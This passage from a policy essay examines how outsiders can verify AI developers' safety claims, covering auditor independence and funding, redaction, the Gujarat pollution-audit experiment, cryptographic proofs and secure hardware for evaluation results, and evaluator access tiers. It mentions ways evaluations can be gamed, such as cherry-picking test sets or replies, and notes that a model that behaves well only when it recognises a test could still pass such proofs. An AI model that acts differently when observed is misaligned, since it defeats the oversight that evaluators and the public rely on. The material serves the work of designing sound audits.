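Critics reply that secrecy also harms safety. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. If evidence is safe to publish only once it is out of date, it may arrive too late to affect a decision. Cotra points out that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately. A company that withholds how it trains or monitors its models may therefore keep rivals from copying its precautions as well as its methods for going faster.

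She also argues that scientists outside the companies have different incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them but they have less to gain from faster development. If these scientists can't see the evidence, mostly the companies' own staff and a few evaluators will interpret it.

These replies suggest that a company should justify each redaction separately, though not that it should publish everything. An auditor can help by judging the reasons in private. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to do this for its pilot report. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions, confirmed that every redaction was marked where it occurred, and agreed that the hidden details were either dangerous or commercially sensitive. It thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute,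 so readers could see where the argument depended on hidden evidence.

According to Brinsa, METR's November 2026 report recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Readers therefore lack the independent opinion they had in 2025, when the redactions were small and mattered less. The lack of endorsement isn't a sign that METR thought the reason was false.

A company may also have reason to limit what an auditor sees, as well as what the auditor publishes. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but every outsider who holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. An auditor can reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive records on the company's premises, using the company's equipment.

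On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the team's six members can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. The company has also given them work computers and office space, and it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

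The team should be able to find problems that METR could not have found from a report and a list of questions. It can look for records that nobody thought to offer, and the company will find it harder to choose in advance what the team sees. Anthropic has no veto, so it can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion. But a published conclusion is less useful to readers if the company can still redact the evidence behind it, as it did in the autumn assessment.

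## Funding and motives of critics and auditors

Auditors who judge evidence that readers can't see should expect readers to ask who pays them. Developers ask the same about their critics. The answer sometimes matters a great deal, but often it doesn't affect whether a criticism is correct.

An interest is anything a person stands to gain or lose from a conclusion, such as money, a job or a friendship. USASP, an association of pain researchers, defines a conflict of interest as an interest that could reasonably be expected to influence, or appear to influence, someone's judgement, so a person can have one and still judge fairly. A bias is a tendency to err in one direction, which people can have without any interest at stake.

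A single error by a critic needn't come from bias. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's tests, included the complaint that METR had not tried two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. A reader pointed out that METR had tried both and found no difference, and the critics corrected the post. The reader didn't need to know the critics' motives to find the mistake. Mistakes by a critic that all favoured the same side would be evidence of bias.

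### When a motive matters

Attacking someone's circumstances instead of their argument is a fallacy when readers can check the argument themselves. The charts in the Mythos Preview card would still have been mislabelled if the reader who found the error had worked for a rival. Anyone can repeat The Midas Project's comparison of OpenAI's safety policy with the company's documents on GPT-5.3-Codex, regardless of who funds the group.

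The motives of critics and auditors matter when readers have to rely on their selection of evidence, testimony or judgement. A critic who publishes three bad answers from a model may have left out 300 good ones. A critic who quotes an unnamed employee is asking readers to believe that the employee exists and said those words. When METR weighs evidence that Anthropic has redacted, readers depend on METR's judgement.

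Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new system card is misleading. A harsh critic objects to 90 percent of misleading cards, but also to 80 percent of sound ones. If this critic objects to the new card, the probability that it is misleading becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

A more discerning critic also objects to 90 percent of misleading cards, but to only 10 percent of sound ones. An objection from this critic raises the probability that a card is misleading to about 69 percent. Both critics object to misleading cards equally often, so the difference in probability comes entirely from how often they object to sound ones.

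The harsh critic's approval is more informative than their objections. If this critic has read the card and doesn't object, the probability that the card is misleading falls from 20 to about 11 percent.

Readers often don't know a critic's record, which these figures describe, but they can use funding as a rough guide instead. A reader who can't tell which of the two critics is objecting, and thinks each equally likely, should put the probability at 33 percent. Learning that a rival company pays the critic might reasonably lower it towards 22 percent. But if the critic points to a contradiction that the reader can verify, the reader can rely on that and ignore the critic's record.

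The same reasoning applies to developers. If a company would describe the risk from its model as low in 90 percent of cases where it was low and in 80 percent of cases where it wasn't, readers would learn almost nothing from that description.

### Interests on every side

Many of the nonprofits that study AI companies depend on a few large donors. The research group Epoch AI lists every donation it has received of at least $70,000 in *Funders*, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the company's May 2021 announcement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

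These connections don't show which way a nonprofit might be biased. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe may welcome alarming findings, but reassuring ones would benefit any shares the donor holds in a developer. An investment made in 2021 also doesn't show what the investor owns or wants today.

Mowshowitz publishes his newsletter on Substack, where readers can pay to support him, so he has a reason to write what they find interesting and perhaps what they already believe. But no developer can cut off his income, and his record is public. He has accepted several of Anthropic's conclusions and disputed others, so his objections are more informative than those of someone who attacks every card.

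Rivals benefit when criticism damages a competitor, and companies use this to cast doubt on their critics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Elon Musk, who controls the rival developer xAI, for possible anti-competitive behaviour. OpenAI was also an interested party, since it was weeks away from facing Musk in court.

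AI companies and their leaders also fund political groups with opposing aims. Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours AI regulation. When either group cites a system card, readers should check that it quotes the card fairly.

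A developer has the most direct interest in its system card because it sells the model. It also controls most of the evidence, so readers rely on its choice of evidence and its statements more than on any critic's.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI was restructuring as a for-profit company, and Musk, one of its co-founders, was suing to stop it. That August, OpenAI subpoenaed both the advocacy group Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode had criticised the restructuring and supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law. According to Calvin, whose account Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoena covered all his private communications about SB 53.

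The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, received two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that the subpoenas suggested Musk was using the group against OpenAI and demanded all its funding sources, including when and how much each donor gave. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI also wanted the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that at least seven nonprofits were involved.

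OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk or other competitors were behind the criticism. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, accused the groups of dodging questions about who was really funding them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

The groups called the subpoenas intimidation. Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation denied receiving money from Musk. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". Particle News also reports that some groups had trouble getting insurance afterwards and that some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

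The subpoenas did not stop California from enacting SB 53 or OpenAI from completing its restructuring in October 2025. Press coverage of the dispute doesn't mention a court ruling on whether the subpoenas were proper, or any proof that Musk had funded the groups that denied it.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, because secret coordination between him and the nonprofits might have mattered in the lawsuit. It might also have explained why a group criticised OpenAI and not xAI, but it would not have shown that the group's arguments about SB 53 were wrong. OpenAI could have asked whether Musk funded the groups without requesting a list of every donor or the groups' conversations with journalists. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, demands that broad can discourage small groups from criticising a company, which leaves readers with fewer critics.

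### METR's money and ties

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence.

METR depends on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need a fee from any developer.

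Some of METR's supporters have had a financial interest in Anthropic. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. METR also has an older, personal connection to Anthropic. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. This connection to METR's present work is distant, and is much weaker evidence of influence than a fee from Anthropic would be.

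*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an online post by METR's founder, listed some of METR's conflicting incentives. At the time, METR was open to donations from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction.

METR still accepts free tokens from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for evaluating a developer's model remove an obstacle to the test. Free tokens for METR's own engineering are more like a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do without. METR calls the tokens "significant" in its account of its funding but doesn't give their value there. *Financial Transparency*, a page from the research nonprofit MATS, does give a value for similar support, putting the free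 ChatGPT and Codex access MATS received from OpenAI at $120,000.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest from personal ties where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant assessment. Open Philanthropy's policy is more specific and requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors whose interests overlap with their work, and to update the list every year. An auditor could keep a similar list and publish the number and type of ties without naming anyone's friends.

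Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger, established industries. Fees could support more evaluators than donations can, but an evaluator that relies on them has a reason to keep its clients happy.

### Whether METR is an independent check

In September 2026, the writer SE Gyges argued that METR is not an independent check on AI companies. METR's own documents considerably support this argument, even though the companies don't pay METR.

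METR needs AI companies' cooperation to do much of its work. After METR admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of its report on four companies, a reader commented that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR also depends heavily on Anthropic. Six of the 14 posts in METR's list of updates for 2026 concern Anthropic's models or systems, so METR would have much less to publish if it lost access to the company.

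Outsiders also can't fully see these relationships. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR, which apply to its funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to secret model access. Some of this secrecy is probably necessary, but it means readers have to rely partly on METR's word that it is independent.

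METR has warned against overstating its role, writing in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early projects on those models were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Its more recent agreements allow it to publish much more.

The best reply is that METR has published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's February evidence on automated research was inadequate, and in November it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either judgement. Replacing METR with another organisation would also not remove the dependence, because any evaluator would need the companies' permission to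 see their private records.

This reply shows that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but it is less convincing about METR's final verdicts. In its 2025 pilot review, its review of the February report and its two reviews of the August report, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low. A friendly evaluator might also criticise the reasoning but accept the conclusion, because criticism of a method harms a developer less than a finding that its model is dangerous.

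But an independent evaluator would also have agreed if the risk really was low. If it had a 95 percent chance of accepting each of four correct conclusions, it would accept all four about 81 percent of the time. Even an evaluator certain to accept them all would be only 1.2 times as likely to produce this record. The four agreements are therefore almost no evidence either way about METR's independence. A case in which METR thought the risk was high would be a much better test.

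Gyges's position is therefore right about METR's dependence on access, but METR's published criticism is good evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced it.

### When auditors work inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, partly to verify any agreement to slow down AI development. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that this could make auditors less impartial, because they would get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights, and find it hard to criticise people who had become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

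Neither of them described a case of this happening at an AI company. Still, the concern is reasonable, and removing payments wouldn't address it. An auditor may give colleagues the benefit of the doubt because they seem honest and capable, without noticing any change in judgement.

Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. These conversations make auditors more effective, but they can also make them sympathetic to the company. A possible compromise is to rotate the auditors on site and have colleagues who have never worked there check their conclusions, though each new auditor would have to learn how the company works.

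### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit and normally choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

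The existing system had safeguards: an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, and the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

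To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other plants without warning the auditors. The table shows the results near the end of the second year. The particulate figures are for airborne dust and soot.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central fund |
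| Auditors' particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Repeated particulate readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Excess of auditors' readings within the limit over repeated ones, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the repeated readings showed that 59 percent did. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

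Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from honest firms joining the experiment. Plants in the reformed system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes support each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

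The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries, and AI evaluation differs in important ways. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, while only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they have different skills. Assigning one at random could send a specialist in deceptive behaviour to assess biological risks. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants, and had cut off utilities at about 10 percent of them in the year before the experiment, whereas METR's reviews depend on the companies' agreement.

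METR is funded by donations, so a developer can't reward a favourable report with a fee. That is part of what the central fund achieved in the pollution experiment. But the developer can still decide whom to invite back, so the most relevant part of the experiment for METR is the rule that plants could not choose or dismiss their auditors. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of friendship, because the auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

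Repeat checks would work best for measured rates, such as how often a model completes harmful requests. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint. If the evaluator had misreported five results, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of being retested, the second team would retest at least one of them about 67 percent of the time. Two honest teams could disagree about whether the overall risk is low, because no single measurement determines the answer. The second team could still check whether the first had left out contrary evidence, provided the developer gave both teams the same access.

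## Proofs that do not depend on trusting the developer

Suppose a system card reports that a model carried out 2 of 100 malicious requests in a private test. Readers can't see the requests, so they have to trust the developer, or an auditor if one vouches for the result. Verified disclosure aims to remove the need to trust either by having the developer publish its claim with a proof or record that anyone can check.

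Outside evaluators, like readers, need proofs that do not depend on trusting the developer. An outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer serves (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

### Commitments

A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The developer publishes:

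c = H(r, m)

Here m is the file, r is a long random number and H is the hash function. When the developer later reveals m and r, anyone can recompute c and compare. The random number protects files that are easy to guess. Without it, a reader could hash every possible number of failures from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

Before running the private test, the developer would commit to the model's weights and to a test plan containing the requests, the settings, the number of attempts and the grading rules. After the test but before release, it would commit to all the transcripts and grades. If it then dropped awkward requests or swapped in a better-behaved checkpoint, the altered file would not match the committed fingerprint.

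The developer can also reveal part of a file and keep the rest private. It hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that a particular transcript was among the 100, it reveals that transcript and at most seven hashes. An auditor could therefore pick transcripts at random, and the developer couldn't substitute more favorable ones.

Commitments are easy to make, but they prove only that a file hasn't changed since the developer published its fingerprint. A file of invented transcripts would pass the same check. A developer could also commit to several versions of the results and reveal only the best one, so readers need to know that there is only one commitment for each test.

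### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment to the weights doesn't show that those weights produced the transcripts. A zero-knowledge proof can show this, because it convinces a reader that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as:

y = F(W, x, r)

The reply y is what the model F gives for the prompt x, using the committed weights W and a random seed r that the company running the model didn't choose.

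Checking such a statement can take much less work than repeating the calculation. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If a developer states that A × B = C, a checker can pick a random column of numbers v and test whether A(Bv) = Cv. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of the trillion that the ordinary method needs. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is about 1 in 2 billion for the prime used in Sable.

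Real proof systems combine many similar checks, and the checker works from commitments instead of the matrices. When a proof is published, no checker is present to choose the random numbers, so the prover derives them from a hash of what it has already committed to. A dishonest prover could keep changing its commitments and trying again, so each attempt's chance of success has to be far smaller than 1 in 2 billion. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable.

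Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, published in February 2026, called them infeasible for such models and proposed checks that need less computation, based on methods for keeping users' prompts private. In November, Anthropic and its academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that produces proofs for replies from Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 110 tokens a second.

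Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a procedure of committing to a model and then proving that each response came from it. According to Pogorelec, the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests. For each 1,024-token request, the prover then makes a proof of about 19 MB, which an ordinary processor with 24 threads can check in about 17 seconds. The overhead per GPU was about 72 times across the test runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with normal serving software on eight H100s.

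That is a lot of computation to add to every reply a company sends, but it is manageable for a test. If each of the 100 requests, together with its reply, fitted into 1,024 tokens, one H100 could make all the proofs in about 16 minutes, and a reader could check them in half an hour.

But the proofs might cover less of the test than a reader expects. Solberg notes that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens. If the model carried out each malicious request 20 percent of the time, a developer that generated three replies to each request and kept the most harmless would report a failure rate of 0.8 percent, even though every reply came from the model.

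Sable closes this gap by proving every token, the sampling and where the reply stops. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model completely. Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

The proof may also describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can vary with how many requests the server is processing at once. This can change a token, and one changed token can change all the later ones. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version differed from that in the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If customers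 use the ordinary version, a failure rate of 2 percent proven for the whole-number version isn't quite the failure rate of the product.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher rather than Anthropic, tries to solve this problem. The model runs as usual while software records its intermediate results. A prover then checks a random sample of the computation, allowing for normal rounding. The provider also commits to its hidden prompts and sampling rule, so it can't secretly change them.

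| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version it covers | Whole-number version | Whole-number version | The model as served, within a rounding tolerance |
| Part of a reply it checks | One token by default | Every token, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens | A random sample |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes by design, though one part still lacks a full proof |
| Reported cost | 72 to 94 times normal serving per GPU | 41 to 50 times running its whole-number model | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof on a model with 0.6 billion parameters |
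| Proof size | About 19 MB | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 8 MiB |

Song's random checks are meant to catch companies that save money by serving a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of a reply's tokens and still pass. That might be good enough for a customer worried about getting a cheaper model, but a developer could turn a harmful answer into a refusal by replacing far fewer tokens. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the cost by a factor of 6.6, and a developer could still replace almost 100 tokens in a 1,000-token reply.

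To verify a failure rate, readers need a proof that covers the score as well as the replies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of this type. The model's architecture, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights and the claimed score are all public. The auditor learns that the committed weights give that score but nothing more about the weights. Because the test sequences are public, the method would have to change for a private test. The developer could commit to the test as well and prove the score on the committed version, but readers might then know that the model failed 2 of 100 requests without knowing what the requests were. The proof would also have to cover the grading if another model graded the replies, and it couldn't cover grading by people.

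All these guarantees assume that the software does what the mathematics describes. FlashProve's developers proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, partly because Claude had helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. But Pogorelec reports that the developers don't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress".

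### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is a less resource-intensive way to show which program ran. The processor runs the program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change from outside, and signs a certificate identifying the code. This certificate is called an attestation, but unlike a company's formal attestation, it doesn't depend on a manager's signature. A reader compares the certificate with the fingerprint of the published source code, and a public log can preserve both for later auditors.

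*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to AI evaluations. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test data and the auditing code into the protected area. The machine runs the benchmark, signs the result and publishes it to a public registry. For the private test, the certificate could give the fingerprints of the model and the set of requests, and show that a grading program anyone can read counted 2 failures. The auditor wouldn't need to see the model's weights, nor the developer the requests.

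The model runs in the ordinary way, so there is no proof to compute and no need for a whole-number version. But readers have to trust the chip maker. Song says this includes trusting the maker's master keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use). The method also works only on processors that support it.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes what can go wrong even when the chip works properly. Several companies use secure hardware to assure customers that nobody can read their prompts. In November 2026, the marketplace OpenRouter cut off one of these companies, Phala, after an investigation into leaked prompts. The breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another company, NEAR AI, the hardware worked properly, but the program inside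 it had an administrative route without a password. An attacker reached that route through a second flaw and ran malicious code.

Both cases concerned privacy, but an attacker or developer who could run code inside the protected area might also alter a test result after the chip had identified the original program. A certificate shows only which code started, so somebody still has to read that code for flaws, which is difficult. Volunteers who reviewed NEAR AI's software noticed the open route in August but missed the two flaws that made it exploitable. Four reviews of another service, one of them by Miller, missed a weakness that would have let an insider read customers' answers.

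An evaluation program is simpler to protect than a public service because it can run once, without a network connection or administrative access, and publish only a score.

### Registration of planned tests

None of these methods prevents a developer from running ten tests and publishing a valid proof for the best one. Registration addresses this by making developers announce tests before they know the results. A developer or auditor would submit an entry to a public register, listing the fingerprints of the weights and test plan, the number of runs and the date the results are due. The register would number and date the entry and prevent anyone from deleting it, so everyone could see if the due date passed without a result.

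Developers would then gain less from staying silent about a bad result, as Dye's model of disclosure implies. The requests can stay secret, because the register only needs to hold a commitment to them. But the register has to be independent of the developers, or at least have copies in several places so that nobody can rewrite it.

Medicine has used registers like this for years. "Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time" (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Ordinary treatment and other things also changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole difference, but the drop is what one would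 expect if researchers had previously been choosing favourable outcomes.

A register is of little use if nobody reads it. In "COMPare" (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the plans the researchers had made beforehand. Fifty-eight of the trials had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and the journals published only 23 of the letters.

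Registering a test takes little effort, but a strict registration rule could discourage exploration. Testers often find new problems by following up something odd that they couldn't have planned for. A developer should be free to publish such findings if it labels them as unplanned. Safety would suffer if a tester ignored a dangerous behaviour because no registered test covered it.

### What remains of the 2 percent claim

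Suppose the developer uses all four methods, and they work.

| Doubt about the 2 percent | Whether the methods remove it |
|---|---|
| The developer tested a different checkpoint from the one it named | Yes, with a commitment to the weights and a proof or hardware certificate for the test |
| It changed the requests or grading rules after seeing the results | Yes, with an earlier commitment to the test plan |
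| It invented the transcripts | Yes, with a proof or certificate; a commitment alone only prevents later changes |
| It kept the best of several replies | Only if the proof or certified program also controls the sampling |
| It counted the failures wrongly | Yes, if a program did the grading and the proof or certificate covers it |
| Customers get a different system | Only if the developer also proves or certifies the live service, including its filters |
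| It left out other tests | Partly; registration reveals missing results only for tests in the register |
| The test was poor | No |
| The model recognised the test | No |
| The model isn't safe enough to release | No |

The developer could still test several sets of requests in private and choose a favorable one. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 percent across all the requests it might use. About 12 percent of random sets of 100 requests would then produce two failures or fewer, and a developer that tried ten sets would have a 72 percent chance of finding at least one. It could then register that set, commit to it and prove the result without putting anything false in the record.

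An auditor can make cherry-picking much harder by choosing the requests after the developer has committed to the weights. For example, the developer could commit to a pool of 10,000 requests, and a public lottery held afterwards would select 100 of them. The developer could still test the model on the pool in advance, but could no longer choose the 100 requests that happened to give the best results. It could also still fill the pool with easy requests, or train the model on them before committing to the weights.

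Someone has to read the requests to judge whether they were too easy. The developer could show them to an auditor, or open the commitment once it has retired the test. Opening the commitment would let the public judge the requests and be sure that they were the original ones, though perhaps a year too late to affect the release. A test of 100 requests is also imprecise. Even if they were a random sample of the requests that matter, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

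A proof also can't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test. It confirms that these weights gave this reply to this prompt, but a model that behaves well only when observed could produce the same proof. A proof could make the evidence that the model recognised the test more trustworthy, for instance by confirming that the model wrote that it was probably in an evaluation.

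Finally, someone has to decide whether a 2 percent failure rate is low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. A proven failure rate can support one step of that argument. If people sent the model 10,000 similar malicious requests a day, a 2 percent rate would mean 200 successes a day, with a confidence interval from about 24 to 700. Whether that is tolerable depends on what each success produces, which could be anything from rude text to working instructions for a weapon.

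## Access for researchers and public authorities

A developer that can prove a test result still chooses which results to prove and who may see the underlying records. How much more outsiders can verify depends on whether the developer grants them access, a law protects their access, or a public authority compels the developer to hand over evidence.

### Granted, protected and compelled access

Most outside evaluators of AI models rely on access granted by a company, which can refuse it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In a written parliamentary answer on 3 December (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026), the minister stated that the institute "continues to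 test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He didn't claim that it tests all of them, so his statement can be true even if a developer withholds one.

No UK law would have changed Anthropic's answer in September. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's rules on AI safety, including the lack of a legal power to obtain access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that officials will see a model before release or learn about incidents.

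A law can require companies to give researchers access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act regulates platforms and search engines, so it gives researchers no general right to examine an AI model.

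Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents. In some circumstances, it can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

| Kind of access | Who can refuse it | Gap it could close | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted by the company | The company | Nobody outside has seen the private records | The company chooses the evaluator, the records and the timing |
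| Protected by law | A regulator or court | The company can shut out critics it dislikes | Critics may reach only the product, not the records |
| Compelled by an authority | A court, if the company challenges the demand | The company selected or withheld the records | Officials may have to keep what they learn secret |

The power to compel disclosure is the most useful of these against a developer that wants to hide something, but officials still have to know that a record exists or word their demand broadly enough to cover it.

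### Tiered access for evaluators

When a system card mentions outside testing, readers often can't tell how much the testers were able to do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three Access Levels as a common way to describe testers' access. Each level specifies what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

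| Level | Use of the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and filters the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, broad topics of the training data, details of safeguards, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Also tool configurations and detailed methods for internal tests | At least 20 business days |
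| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

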